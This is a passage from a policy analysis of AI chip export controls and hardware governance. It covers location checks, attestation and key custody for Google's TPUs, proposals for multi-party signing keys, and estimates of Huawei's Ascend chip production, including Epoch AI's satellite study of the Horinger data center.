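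This is good enough to rule out China in many places. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. But part of Malaysia and several Indonesian islands are within 100 km of Singapore, so even a one-millisecond reply doesn't establish which country the chip is in. Google's data center in Hamina, Finland, is less than 50 km from Russia, which is also under a US arms embargo. A chip would have to answer a server in Hamina in well under half a millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border.

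Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, which requires a trusted server close to the chip and a fast route between them. A typical check would be less precise, and even the best can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart.

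A slow reply proves very little, because a busy network may have caused the delay. A fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's key was nearby at that moment. Somebody who extracted the key could leave a small computer near the server to answer in the chip's place, so the result also depends on who controls the keys. The method does not reveal who is using the chip or for what purpose.

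### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could carry them out. He recalled the reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about the discussions. Foster supports the bill, so his account would be fairly weak evidence on its own.

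Nvidia's own software is better evidence that checking chips' locations is workable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to monitor their GPUs across different data centers. It uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. It would be unlikely to impose this on customers if it thought the idea unworkable.

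The industry group still has a point about testing. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if they were all Blackwells, that would be only about 3 percent of the 3 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had reported by October 2025. The tool also relies on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. Nvidia supports this only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts or what happens to operators that refuse. Fleet Intelligence has mostly run for customers who chose to install it, and they are a much easier test than smugglers would be.

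But the objection applies mainly to location signals. Audits and signed statements are neither new nor untested, and under the June text Commerce may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. A separate complaint came from Nvidia, which argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). But the June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area, or a location check that needs hardware changes.

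Google would have to provide its own software for any TPUs that Commerce wanted to locate by signal. For chips in its own buildings, Google would have good reason to prefer making statements about their location, because it must already keep an inventory and would not have to let an outside server contact machines deep inside its network.

### Three TPUs in Singapore

Suppose Google ships three TPUs to Singapore after the requirement takes effect. It sells one to a local data center company and puts the other two in its own building, where it rents one to a customer and uses the other to train Gemini. The June text applies to all three because it uses the usual legal meaning of "export" and has no exemption for chips that a company sends to itself.

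A location check adds the most for the TPU that Google sold, because the buyer could resell it to a smuggler. Google no longer controls the building and can't promise that the chip is still there, so Commerce would probably need audits or location signals. Commerce can also accept statements from a foreign company it considers reliable, but the text's condition about control mentions only US companies, so it is unclear how a Singapore company would meet it. The evidence would come from both Google and the buyer, because Google would supply the software and the buyer would run the machine. If the buyer were Oracle, which is headquartered in the United States, it could provide its own statement of where its chips are.

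A rented TPU stays in Google's building, so it would pass every location check even if the customer were a Chinese company using it over the internet. The bill requires Commerce to study ways of detecting both illegal access and diversion, but the mechanism it then requires only has to detect diversion. BIS would have to rely on the November 2026 remote-access rule for the customer's identity.

Google could make the required statement for the TPUs it uses itself if Commerce accepted its certification that it securely and continuously controls the chips, including during repair and disposal. This is close to an exemption, because the company that owns the chip and the building also confirms that the chip is there. As a measure against smuggling, it is reasonable for the same reasons as the licensing exemption for US companies. Google would still have to count the chips, which might reveal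 a theft by an employee or a repair contractor, and a false statement would be an export violation.

A location signal would add very little to Google's statement, because Google would write the software that answers, run the network that carries the signal and probably hold the keys. An outside server with keys that Google could not copy would make a false location harder to report, but it could contact only the chips on its list. If Google listed 50,000 TPUs in Singapore and ran 60,000, all 50,000 could answer correctly and the check would miss the other 10,000. To find them, BIS would need delivery figures from Google's suppliers, or inspectors who counted every rack in the building.

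The June text gives Commerce the power to get those figures. Commerce could record the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or shipping the chips, including Broadcom. The record could also include TPUs that Google sent to Finland before the law took effect, which the requirement for a mechanism would not cover unless Google transferred them again. This power could be more useful than the location checks for overseeing an integrated developer, but Commerce doesn't have to use it. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. If Google trains its largest models in the United States, even a compulsory record would leave out most of the computing power that matters, because the text does not apply to chips there.

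## Who would hold the keys to governance features on a developer's own chips

A location signal from a TPU is weak evidence if Google writes the software that sends it and holds the secret keys. Every other hardware-enabled mechanism (a feature in or around a chip that lets someone verify or limit its use) has the same problem, because a regulator's reason to believe a chip's report nearly always depends on a secret key.

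### How a chip makes a statement that others can check

A chip that signs messages has a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. It signs a message with the private key, which stays inside the chip. Anyone may have the public key and use it to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has changed the message since.

Google puts a small security chip called Titan on its servers and network equipment. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, each Titan generates its own private key during manufacture, and Google keeps a registry of certified records so it can later recognize genuine chips.

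The key identifies the chip but reveals nothing about the software the machine is running. That takes a hardware root of trust, a component that starts from code nobody can change and checks everything that loads afterwards. When a machine with a Titan chip powers on:

1. Titan stops the main processor from running anything.
2. Titan runs permanent code from its own read-only memory and tests whether anyone has tampered with its memory.
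3. This code checks the signature on Titan's firmware (the low-level software that operates a chip) and loads it.
4. Titan reads the main processor's startup firmware and checks the signature on that too.
5. Titan lets the main processor start. The main processor can then measure the software it loads next and send Titan the results.

Measuring a piece of software means calculating its digest, a short code that changes completely if a single character of the software changes. A measured startup therefore produces a list of digests that shows exactly what the machine loaded.

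In an attestation, whoever requests it sends a random number, as in a location check, and the root of trust signs that number together with this list of digests. Whoever checks the attestation then compares the digests with those of approved software.

That person still has to know that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program on somebody's laptop. A certificate authority, often the chip's manufacturer, signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.

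The certificate authority's key and the key that signs firmware therefore matter more than the key inside any single chip. Someone with the first can certify a chip that doesn't exist, and someone with the second can make genuine chips run software that reports falsely. Carmakers face the same risk. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes a root key, controlled by the manufacturer, that authorizes the other keys used to sign a car's software, and notes that the whole fleet's security depends on strict control of the signing keys.

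Attestation has limits even if the key holders are honest. It shows which software a chip is running, but somebody has to read that software to find out what it does. It also covers only the chips that somebody queries.

### Licenses, meters and guarantees

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to a working product.

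A usage license is a signed permission that a chip must receive periodically to keep working. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organization RAND in which a GPU would drop to 1 percent of its performance when its license expired. Another design would spread thousands of off-switches, each made of about 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Ten thousand of them would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for defenses against physical attack.

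Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a license doesn't require an internet connection, since the operator can load it by any route. Deciding how long a license should last is harder. If it lasts three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. A single Ironwood pod can perform more than 10^26 FLOP in less time, so such a license might not stop a training run that had just begun. A one-week license would stop it, but a long failure at the licensing office could then halt a data center.

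Metering means counting the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, so they would do little to stop an operator from falsifying the total. Combining counts from many chips is also difficult because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. If A adds B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip pass on a list with a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips exchange during training.

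One of their examples fits an integrated developer well. A company with its own data center says it uses 80 percent of its computing power for inference and 20 percent for training, when it is using all of it for one training run. An outsider would have trouble disproving the claim from electricity records, but the meters would show which chips had contributed to the model.

The meters might still record less compute than the law requires developers to count. Petrie and Aarne note that their method could miss work whose results a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at generating training data. The European Commission generally counts the compute used for that work.

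One ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and sign a certificate if the work met a rule, such as a limit on training compute. The regulator would see the certificate but not the model. A secure enclosure around the hardware would either show signs of tampering or disable the chip if someone broke in. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties in charge could update the rules later.

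| Proposal | What the key holder controls | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation built on existing commercial chips | Which chips and software pass as genuine | Near-term |
| Attestation that could resist a hostile state | The same | Requires R&D |
| Metering on the chip | Which compute totals pass as genuine | Requires R&D |
| Usage licenses enforced by the chip | Whether the chip runs | Requires R&D |
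| FlexHEGs | Which rules apply and whether the work met them | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures to start | Whether a run begins | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip designers built flexHEGs into their products, the new chips would displace the old ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

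A faster option, which might take two to four years, is to put the guarantee processor in the network card, which a company other than the chip's designer can replace. This would probably work less well for TPUs. The chips in a pod exchange data over their own links, and one pod is large enough for a frontier training run, so little of the relevant traffic might pass through the network card. Sealed enclosures are also awkward, because one failed TPU disrupts the routing of data between its neighbors and someone has to be able to replace it. Google would probably have to build the feature into the TPU itself, which would make outsiders even more dependent on Google.

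### Why custody matters more for a TPU

When a cloud company runs Nvidia chips in its data center, Nvidia is the one that vouches for them. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 GPU at manufacture, and the GPU starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU can then produce an attestation for a secure area of the server's main processor to verify. Nvidia's tool for checking locations is separate and needs newer chips.

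A cloud company that wanted to send a regulator a false attestation would have to defeat the chip's security or get Nvidia's help. Nvidia isn't neutral, because the cloud company is its customer, but helping one customer hide a training run would risk the trust of all the others.

| Role | Nvidia chip in a cloud company's data center | TPU that Google uses itself |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the chip and vouches for its key | Nvidia | Google |
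| Signs the firmware | Nvidia | Google |
| Runs the chip | Cloud company | Google |
| Checks the attestation | Customer, cloud company or an outside service | Google |
| Could gain from a false compute total | Developer | Google |

Google could let an outside company verify its TPUs. Its cloud business has its own verification service, which Kolga and Lo (2025) presented to customers in *Innovate with Confidential Computing*. But *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports that customers of one Google product for processing sensitive data can now use Intel's verification service instead. Extending this option to TPUs would not be enough by itself, because Intel would still have to rely on Google's word about which keys belong to genuine TPUs.

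When Google sells a TPU to Meta, Google vouches for the chip and Meta runs it, just as Nvidia vouches for the chips it sells and its customers run them. Google has no obvious reason to help a competitor understate its compute. But if Anthropic rents TPUs in Google's data center to train Claude, Google both runs the machines and vouches for them, although Anthropic still can't forge an attestation without Google's help.

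### What Google has already built

Google designed its first Titan chips in 2014, before governments took an interest in this kind of hardware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that Titan chips now draw on OpenTitan, an open-source root-of-trust design that anyone can inspect. Google also contributes to Caliptra, an open-source industry project for a root of trust inside the processor package, where it is harder for an attacker to reach than on the circuit board. Google says Caliptra serves processors including TPUs.

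Google keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline device that works only if a quorum of people approve. That is a good defense against a thief or a dishonest engineer. But Google describes no role for outsiders in the quorum, so its management could presumably get a signature whenever it wanted one.

The best evidence of how attestation works on TPUs comes from Private AI Compute, a service that uses Gemini to process personal data from people's phones. Google launched it in November 2025, aiming to prevent anyone, including Google, from seeing the data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the servers attest to an internal Google service, which compares the results with internal reference values and gives working credentials only to servers that pass. Google publishes a digest of new software in a public ledger before that software handles any users'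 requests.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) listed 11 findings, none above medium risk, and concluded that users would be well protected from malicious insiders. But they found that the data could be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google designs the TPU and runs the central service that determines which servers are genuine. The reviewers considered this exposure unavoidable, because a chip has to work on unencrypted data and its designer could always build in a way to copy that data.

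A regulator who used the same system to check Google's training compute would be in much the same position as those users. One engineer would find it hard to falsify the total, but Google's management could still order staff to do it.

The regulator also could not have checked the system from outside, because at the time of the review only Google and auditors whom Google let into its internal systems could verify whether someone had compromised the service. The instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The review left out the platform for the system's ordinary processors, and the consultants had to rely on Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data.

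One part of Private AI Compute does protect users from Google as a whole. Users' requests pass through relays run by the network companies Cloudflare and Fastly. The relay company can see the user's internet address but can't read the request, while Google can read the request but doesn't get the address. Google can't connect the two without the relay company's help, except through some difficult ways of matching requests by their timing. So Google has already given an outside company a role that its own management can't simply override. It did so to attract users, however, and would have less to gain from doing the same for a regulator.

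### Five ways to assign the keys

The table assumes that TPUs have both attestation and usage licenses.

| Who holds the keys | Who could forge a statement | Who could shut chips down | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google alone | Google | Google | Google |
| A government | That government | That government | Its officials, now and in future |
| An independent body | The body | The body | Its staff and whoever appoints and funds them |
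| Five holders, three of whom must sign | Any three acting together | Any three acting together | Enough holders that no three collude |
| Google, with open designs and public logs | Google, at the risk of discovery | Google, in public view | Google, and the outsiders who inspect the designs and logs |

In every row, Google would still design the silicon, so people would also have to trust that the chip contains what the design shows.

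Leaving the keys with Google would require almost nothing new, because Google already has the systems. It would help a regulator worried about honest mistakes or a few rogue employees. If the government held the keys instead, Google could no longer certify a TPU that doesn't exist, but officials would gain considerable power over the company and its customers.

An independent certificate authority would have to issue a certificate for every TPU, probably at the packaging plant, so it would also end up with a useful list of all certified TPUs. BIS has no such list. Google could leave some TPUs uncertified, but then TSMC's production figures would be higher than the number of certificates.

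Open designs and public logs don't change who holds the keys, but they make misuse easier to notice. If Google had to publish the code and digest of all its TPU firmware, and then installed an unpublished version that undercounted FLOP, the attestations would contain a digest that wasn't in the log. If Google published that version, anyone could read its code. This works only if someone outside Google receives the attestations and compares them with the log. The current ledger for Private AI Compute falls short because it publishes only digests, which show that software has changed but not what it does.

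These arrangements can also be combined. For example, an independent body could issue the certificates while Google kept signing its own firmware and published all of it.

### Three signatures out of five

Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept new firmware only if a set number of parties approve it. Suppose Google, BIS, an independent testing body, an auditing firm and a representative of Google's cloud customers each hold a key for the firmware of the TPU's meter. Every TPU stores the five public keys and installs new firmware only if three of the five holders have signed it.

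Google finds a bug in the meter and writes a correction. The testing body and the customers' representative read the code and sign it. Google signs too, which gives the TPUs the three signatures they need to install it. The chips count each holder only once, so Google can't supply all three signatures itself.

If Google wanted firmware that reported only half the FLOP, it would have to persuade or deceive two of the other holders. BIS would also need two others to agree before it could add a feature that copied customers' data. Someone who stole one key could do nothing with it alone. If BIS and the auditing firm stopped answering, the other three could still issue a security fix.

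If *k* of *n* holders must sign an update, any *k* of them can approve a bad one and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block a good one. With three of five, each takes three holders. Requiring four signatures would make a bad update harder to approve, but any two holders could then block every correction.

The key that certifies new TPUs needs the same protection. Otherwise Google could, without changing the meter's firmware, certify a device that reports false readings.

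Splitting the keys adds little protection if the other four holders sign whatever Google sends them, and checking the code first takes expertise. Even the NCC Group consultants, who review code professionally, found the code they reviewed complex and hard to navigate. The holders could check more effectively if they had to approve only a small, separate program for the meter, which is an argument for a dedicated guarantee processor.

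Licenses need a different rule from updates. If every license needed three signatures, any three holders could stop every TPU by refusing to renew. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a license could be valid if any one of several major states signed it, so that a shutdown would require all of them to refuse. The same rule could work within one country, but a developer that designs its own chips, such as Google, could not be one of the signers, because it could then renew its own licenses forever.

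### Security, foreign customers and the power to switch chips off

Nvidia's argument that hackers could exploit a kill switch is a serious objection to usage licenses. Someone who stole the licensing key, or blocked the office that issues licenses, might be able to stop data centers across the country. The argument is weaker against attestation and metering, because a stolen key would let the thief make false statements but the chips would keep running.

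It is harder to say whether any of this hardware could withstand attacks by the company that designed it. Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced groups and states. Companies would mostly look for flaws in software, while states could open up and alter individual chips in specialized laboratories. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't alter thousands of chips one by one, and that the greater danger is a change to the design or manufacturing process that affects a whole production run. Google is a commercial company, but it has the TPU's complete design, controls changes to it, and has as much time alone with the chips as it wants.

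Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. The chance that the sample includes at least one of *n* altered chips is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

Sampling one in a thousand from a million Ironwoods would take 1,000 chips. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about 63 percent if 1,000 of the million were altered, and above 99 percent if 5,000 were. At Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 per chip, the sample would cost about $12 million if the tests destroyed every chip. Laboratory work would add to that, and the inspectors would have to be able to recognize an altered chip.

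Another defense is to use two guarantee processors from different manufacturers and lock the device if their outputs disagree. Google would then need the other manufacturer's help to cheat, although a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

Petrie and Aarne also think that fairly modest security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. That seems right for Google. Designing a TPU that misreported its own work would involve many engineers, any of whom could go to the authorities.

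Foreign customers have different worries. A German bank might reasonably wonder what else a TPU did if Washington held its keys. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any mechanism that gives the United States this kind of leverage. Open designs would help, as would a rule that users always know what the chip is verifying and can refuse the check.

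Some customers already rely on Google's security hardware. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it had built a platform for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, with Titan as a root of trust. Apple competes with Google in smartphones, so its decision is some evidence that a rival can trust Google's hardware, but Apple is an American company, and Intel and Nvidia were also involved. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists an upcoming chip, the TPU 8tx, for confidential work by governments and regulated businesses. Commercial demand may therefore pay for much of the attestation technology. But customers want proof that Google isn't looking at their data, and Google has less commercial reason to give a regulator proof of what Google itself is doing.

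The power to switch chips off is the most contentious part. A government could use it against a company that had displeased it. So could Google, which could shut down Meta's TPUs if it held the license keys for the TPUs it sells. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow some minimum use, such as work on small clusters or with models that the authorities have already approved as safe. But if this permanent exception had a security flaw, nobody could correct it without the users' cooperation.

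A shutdown key would add little to what the US government can already do to Google. Remote shutdown is most useful for chips that have gone missing in a country where American courts have no power. Google's data centers have known addresses, and its executives have to obey court orders. But the government lacks reliable information about how Google uses its TPUs. Attestation and metering could provide that information with an outside certificate authority and without a shutdown key.

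## Huawei as an integrated chip designer and AI developer in China

Huawei, like Google, is an integrated developer, so comparing the two helps separate the effects of integration from the effects of Google being a US company. For example, an American court can order Google to hand over the logs of a training run, but it has no practical way to get similar logs from Huawei.

### Ascend chips and the companies that use them

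Huawei calls its accelerators Ascend. Many of the processors in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, reportedly came from TSMC, but the newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Huawei uses the chips in its own data centers, rents them out through Huawei Cloud and trains its Pangu models on them.

Huawei has told the public more about at least one Pangu model than Google has about Gemini. Its 2025 technical report on Pangu Ultra, a dense model, gives 135 billion parameters, 13.2 trillion training tokens and 8,192 Ascend chips. The short formula for training compute then gives:

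6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Integrated developers can therefore disclose their training compute, and Google has chosen not to do so for Gemini.

Huawei also sells Ascend chips to other developers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 with faster memory, at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). When DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes delays to DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. Huawei's engineers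 may well have learned a lot about a competitor's model, much as Google could learn about Claude. This conflict of interest arises when one company both sells chips and develops models, and it would exist in any country.

Few Ascend chips are likely to be abroad, where foreign governments could inspect them. In June 2026, Huawei was considering deploying them in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September, it had shelved its overseas plans because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

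### What US rules still reach

US rules have the most effect on Huawei's foreign suppliers. The foreign direct product rule bars TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei without a US license. Since December 2024, the United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before then, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also obtained wafers and memory through smuggling, but memory now limits its output more than anything else.

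BIS has also tried to control the finished chips. General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations bars anyone from buying, using, financing or servicing an item subject to US export law if they know of a violation connected with it. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) presumes that the prohibition covers the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasons that Huawei probably needed one US license to send the designs to a factory and another to get the chips back, because the design software or the factory's tools depend on US technology. A buyer is supposed to ask its supplier whether those licenses exist. The only stated exception is for taking a chip apart or testing it to find out what it can do.

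The list predates the Ascend 950, but BIS calls the list illustrative. The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, well above the 4,800 limit.

The guidance gives a data center in Brazil, or its bank, a strong reason to avoid Ascend chips, but it gives BIS no information about the chips in China. Nobody there has to report to BIS how many chips Huawei made or what it trained on them, and BIS can't send inspectors unless China agrees.

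Huawei can also serve foreign customers without exporting any hardware. According to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a cluster of 950DTs built for customers abroad began operating in a southern Chinese coastal city in November 2026, at a cost of 1 billion yuan ($150 million). This reverses the usual remote-access problem, since foreign customers are renting Chinese chips. BIS's guidance doesn't cover whether a German company that rents such a chip over the internet is "using" it.

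### Estimating how many Ascend chips exist

Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from Broadcom's published revenue. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange and has no supplier like Broadcom whose accounts would reveal its orders, so Epoch estimates its chip production from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It starts with analysts' estimates of how many wafers CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devotes to HBM, then allows for defects, other buyers and a five-month delay before the chips are finished. It adds imported and smuggled memory and divides the total by the amount each chip needs.

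Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more easily available memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

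The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because half of Epoch's total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans. The figure for Chinese HBM is also open to doubt. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the source. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on CXMT and XMC, the total would be 1.26 million.

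Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes this as a roughly 25-fold gap.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei than Epoch is. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies that it now makes less than 0.5 percent. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is just under 4 percent, but about 0.5 percent if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM. The disagreement may therefore be more about how many stockpiled and smuggled parts Huawei can use than about how much Chinese factories can produce.

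Others have tried to estimate all the AI computing power available to China, regardless of who made the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much computing power China's AI companies needed and arrived at 2.8 million. The second analysis acknowledges a lot of guesswork and was done with the first figure already known, so the close agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

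### The Horinger study

None of these totals show where the chips are. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of one site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the researchers estimated the number of chips from satellite photographs.

Epoch's researchers bought high-resolution images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much computing a building can support. The researchers left out the North zone because it had very few cooling towers. Two buildings in each of the other zones had far more. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, Epoch estimated that these four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing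 equipment.

Epoch concluded that three of the four buildings were operating by August. One satellite image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Epoch expected the fourth building to start operating in December, partly because the local government had announced a completion filing for it.

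Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then reduces the capacity to allow for empty racks. About 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger district were reportedly in use, which lowers the total for all four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216. The three buildings that were running had 170 megawatts.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch inferred the chip models from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or one chip for every 1.5 kilowatts. At 0.76 H100-equivalents for each 910C, Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

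Epoch's 90 percent interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, that is between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, so Horinger is far smaller even at the top of the interval.

The exact number is less reliable. Epoch applied the average occupancy of a whole district to buildings that may be much fuller or emptier. It found that Horinger would have used 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible. But Epoch had also used those sales estimates to choose the chips, so this check would catch only a large error. An error as large as the one in Epoch's Trainium2 estimate would leave Horinger with only 45,000 H100-equivalents.

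Epoch may also have missed a larger site. It searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of them Huawei's own campus at Wuhu. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would together roughly equal Horinger's capacity.

Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but that is still enough to train a very large model. If Huawei could run the whole site as one cluster, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, a training run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. As with Google's data centers, outsiders can't see whether Huawei is training a large model there or renting the chips to thousands of small customers.

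### What the Chinese authorities can see

Large building projects in China go through an official review of their expected energy use, and state-owned companies run most of the electricity grid, so Chinese officials can learn about a large data center without looking for vapor above its cooling towers. The local government at Horinger knew about the campus from the start, since land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony.

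The central government also counts computing power nationally. Under its East Data, West Computing program, which encourages companies to build data centers in the country's interior, it aimed for a national total of 300 × 10^18 operations per second at 32-bit precision in 2025. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023. A government must collect figures from operators to tell whether it has met such a target, but figures collected for an economic plan may be unreliable because local officials have reason to exaggerate their progress. The US government has no comparable total.

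The authorities learn less about compute from model registration. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can ask about the training data and the algorithm. The rules have no compute threshold, and they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. An internal Pangu model could therefore fall outside this system, just as an internal Gemini model could fall largely outside California's.

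Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees through a trade union committee, though outside scholars have questioned how much control this gives the employees. The state's role in Huawei's suppliers is clearer. State-backed funds are major shareholders in SMIC, and the city of Hefei helped finance CXMT. Officials could therefore check Huawei's figures against the number of processors SMIC made and the memory CXMT delivered. Owning shares doesn't automatically give the state those records, but China's intelligence law obliges companies to cooperate with the security services.

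China still has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on one (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). It had made a similar promise in July (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). The law might cover computing power as well as data and algorithms, but the evidence is a news digest, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which gives no timetable. Nobody outside the government yet knows whether the law would require Huawei to report its training compute.

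### How much depends on the home country

| Information | US government, about Google | US government, about Huawei | Chinese government, about Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Could require TSMC to report them | Estimates from memory supply | Could ask SMIC and CXMT |
| Capacity of a data center | Permits, electricity records, inspection | Satellite images | Permits, electricity records, inspection |
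| Training logs | By legal demand | None without Huawei's or China's cooperation | By official demand |

(Intelligence agencies may know more than the table suggests, but they don't publish it.)

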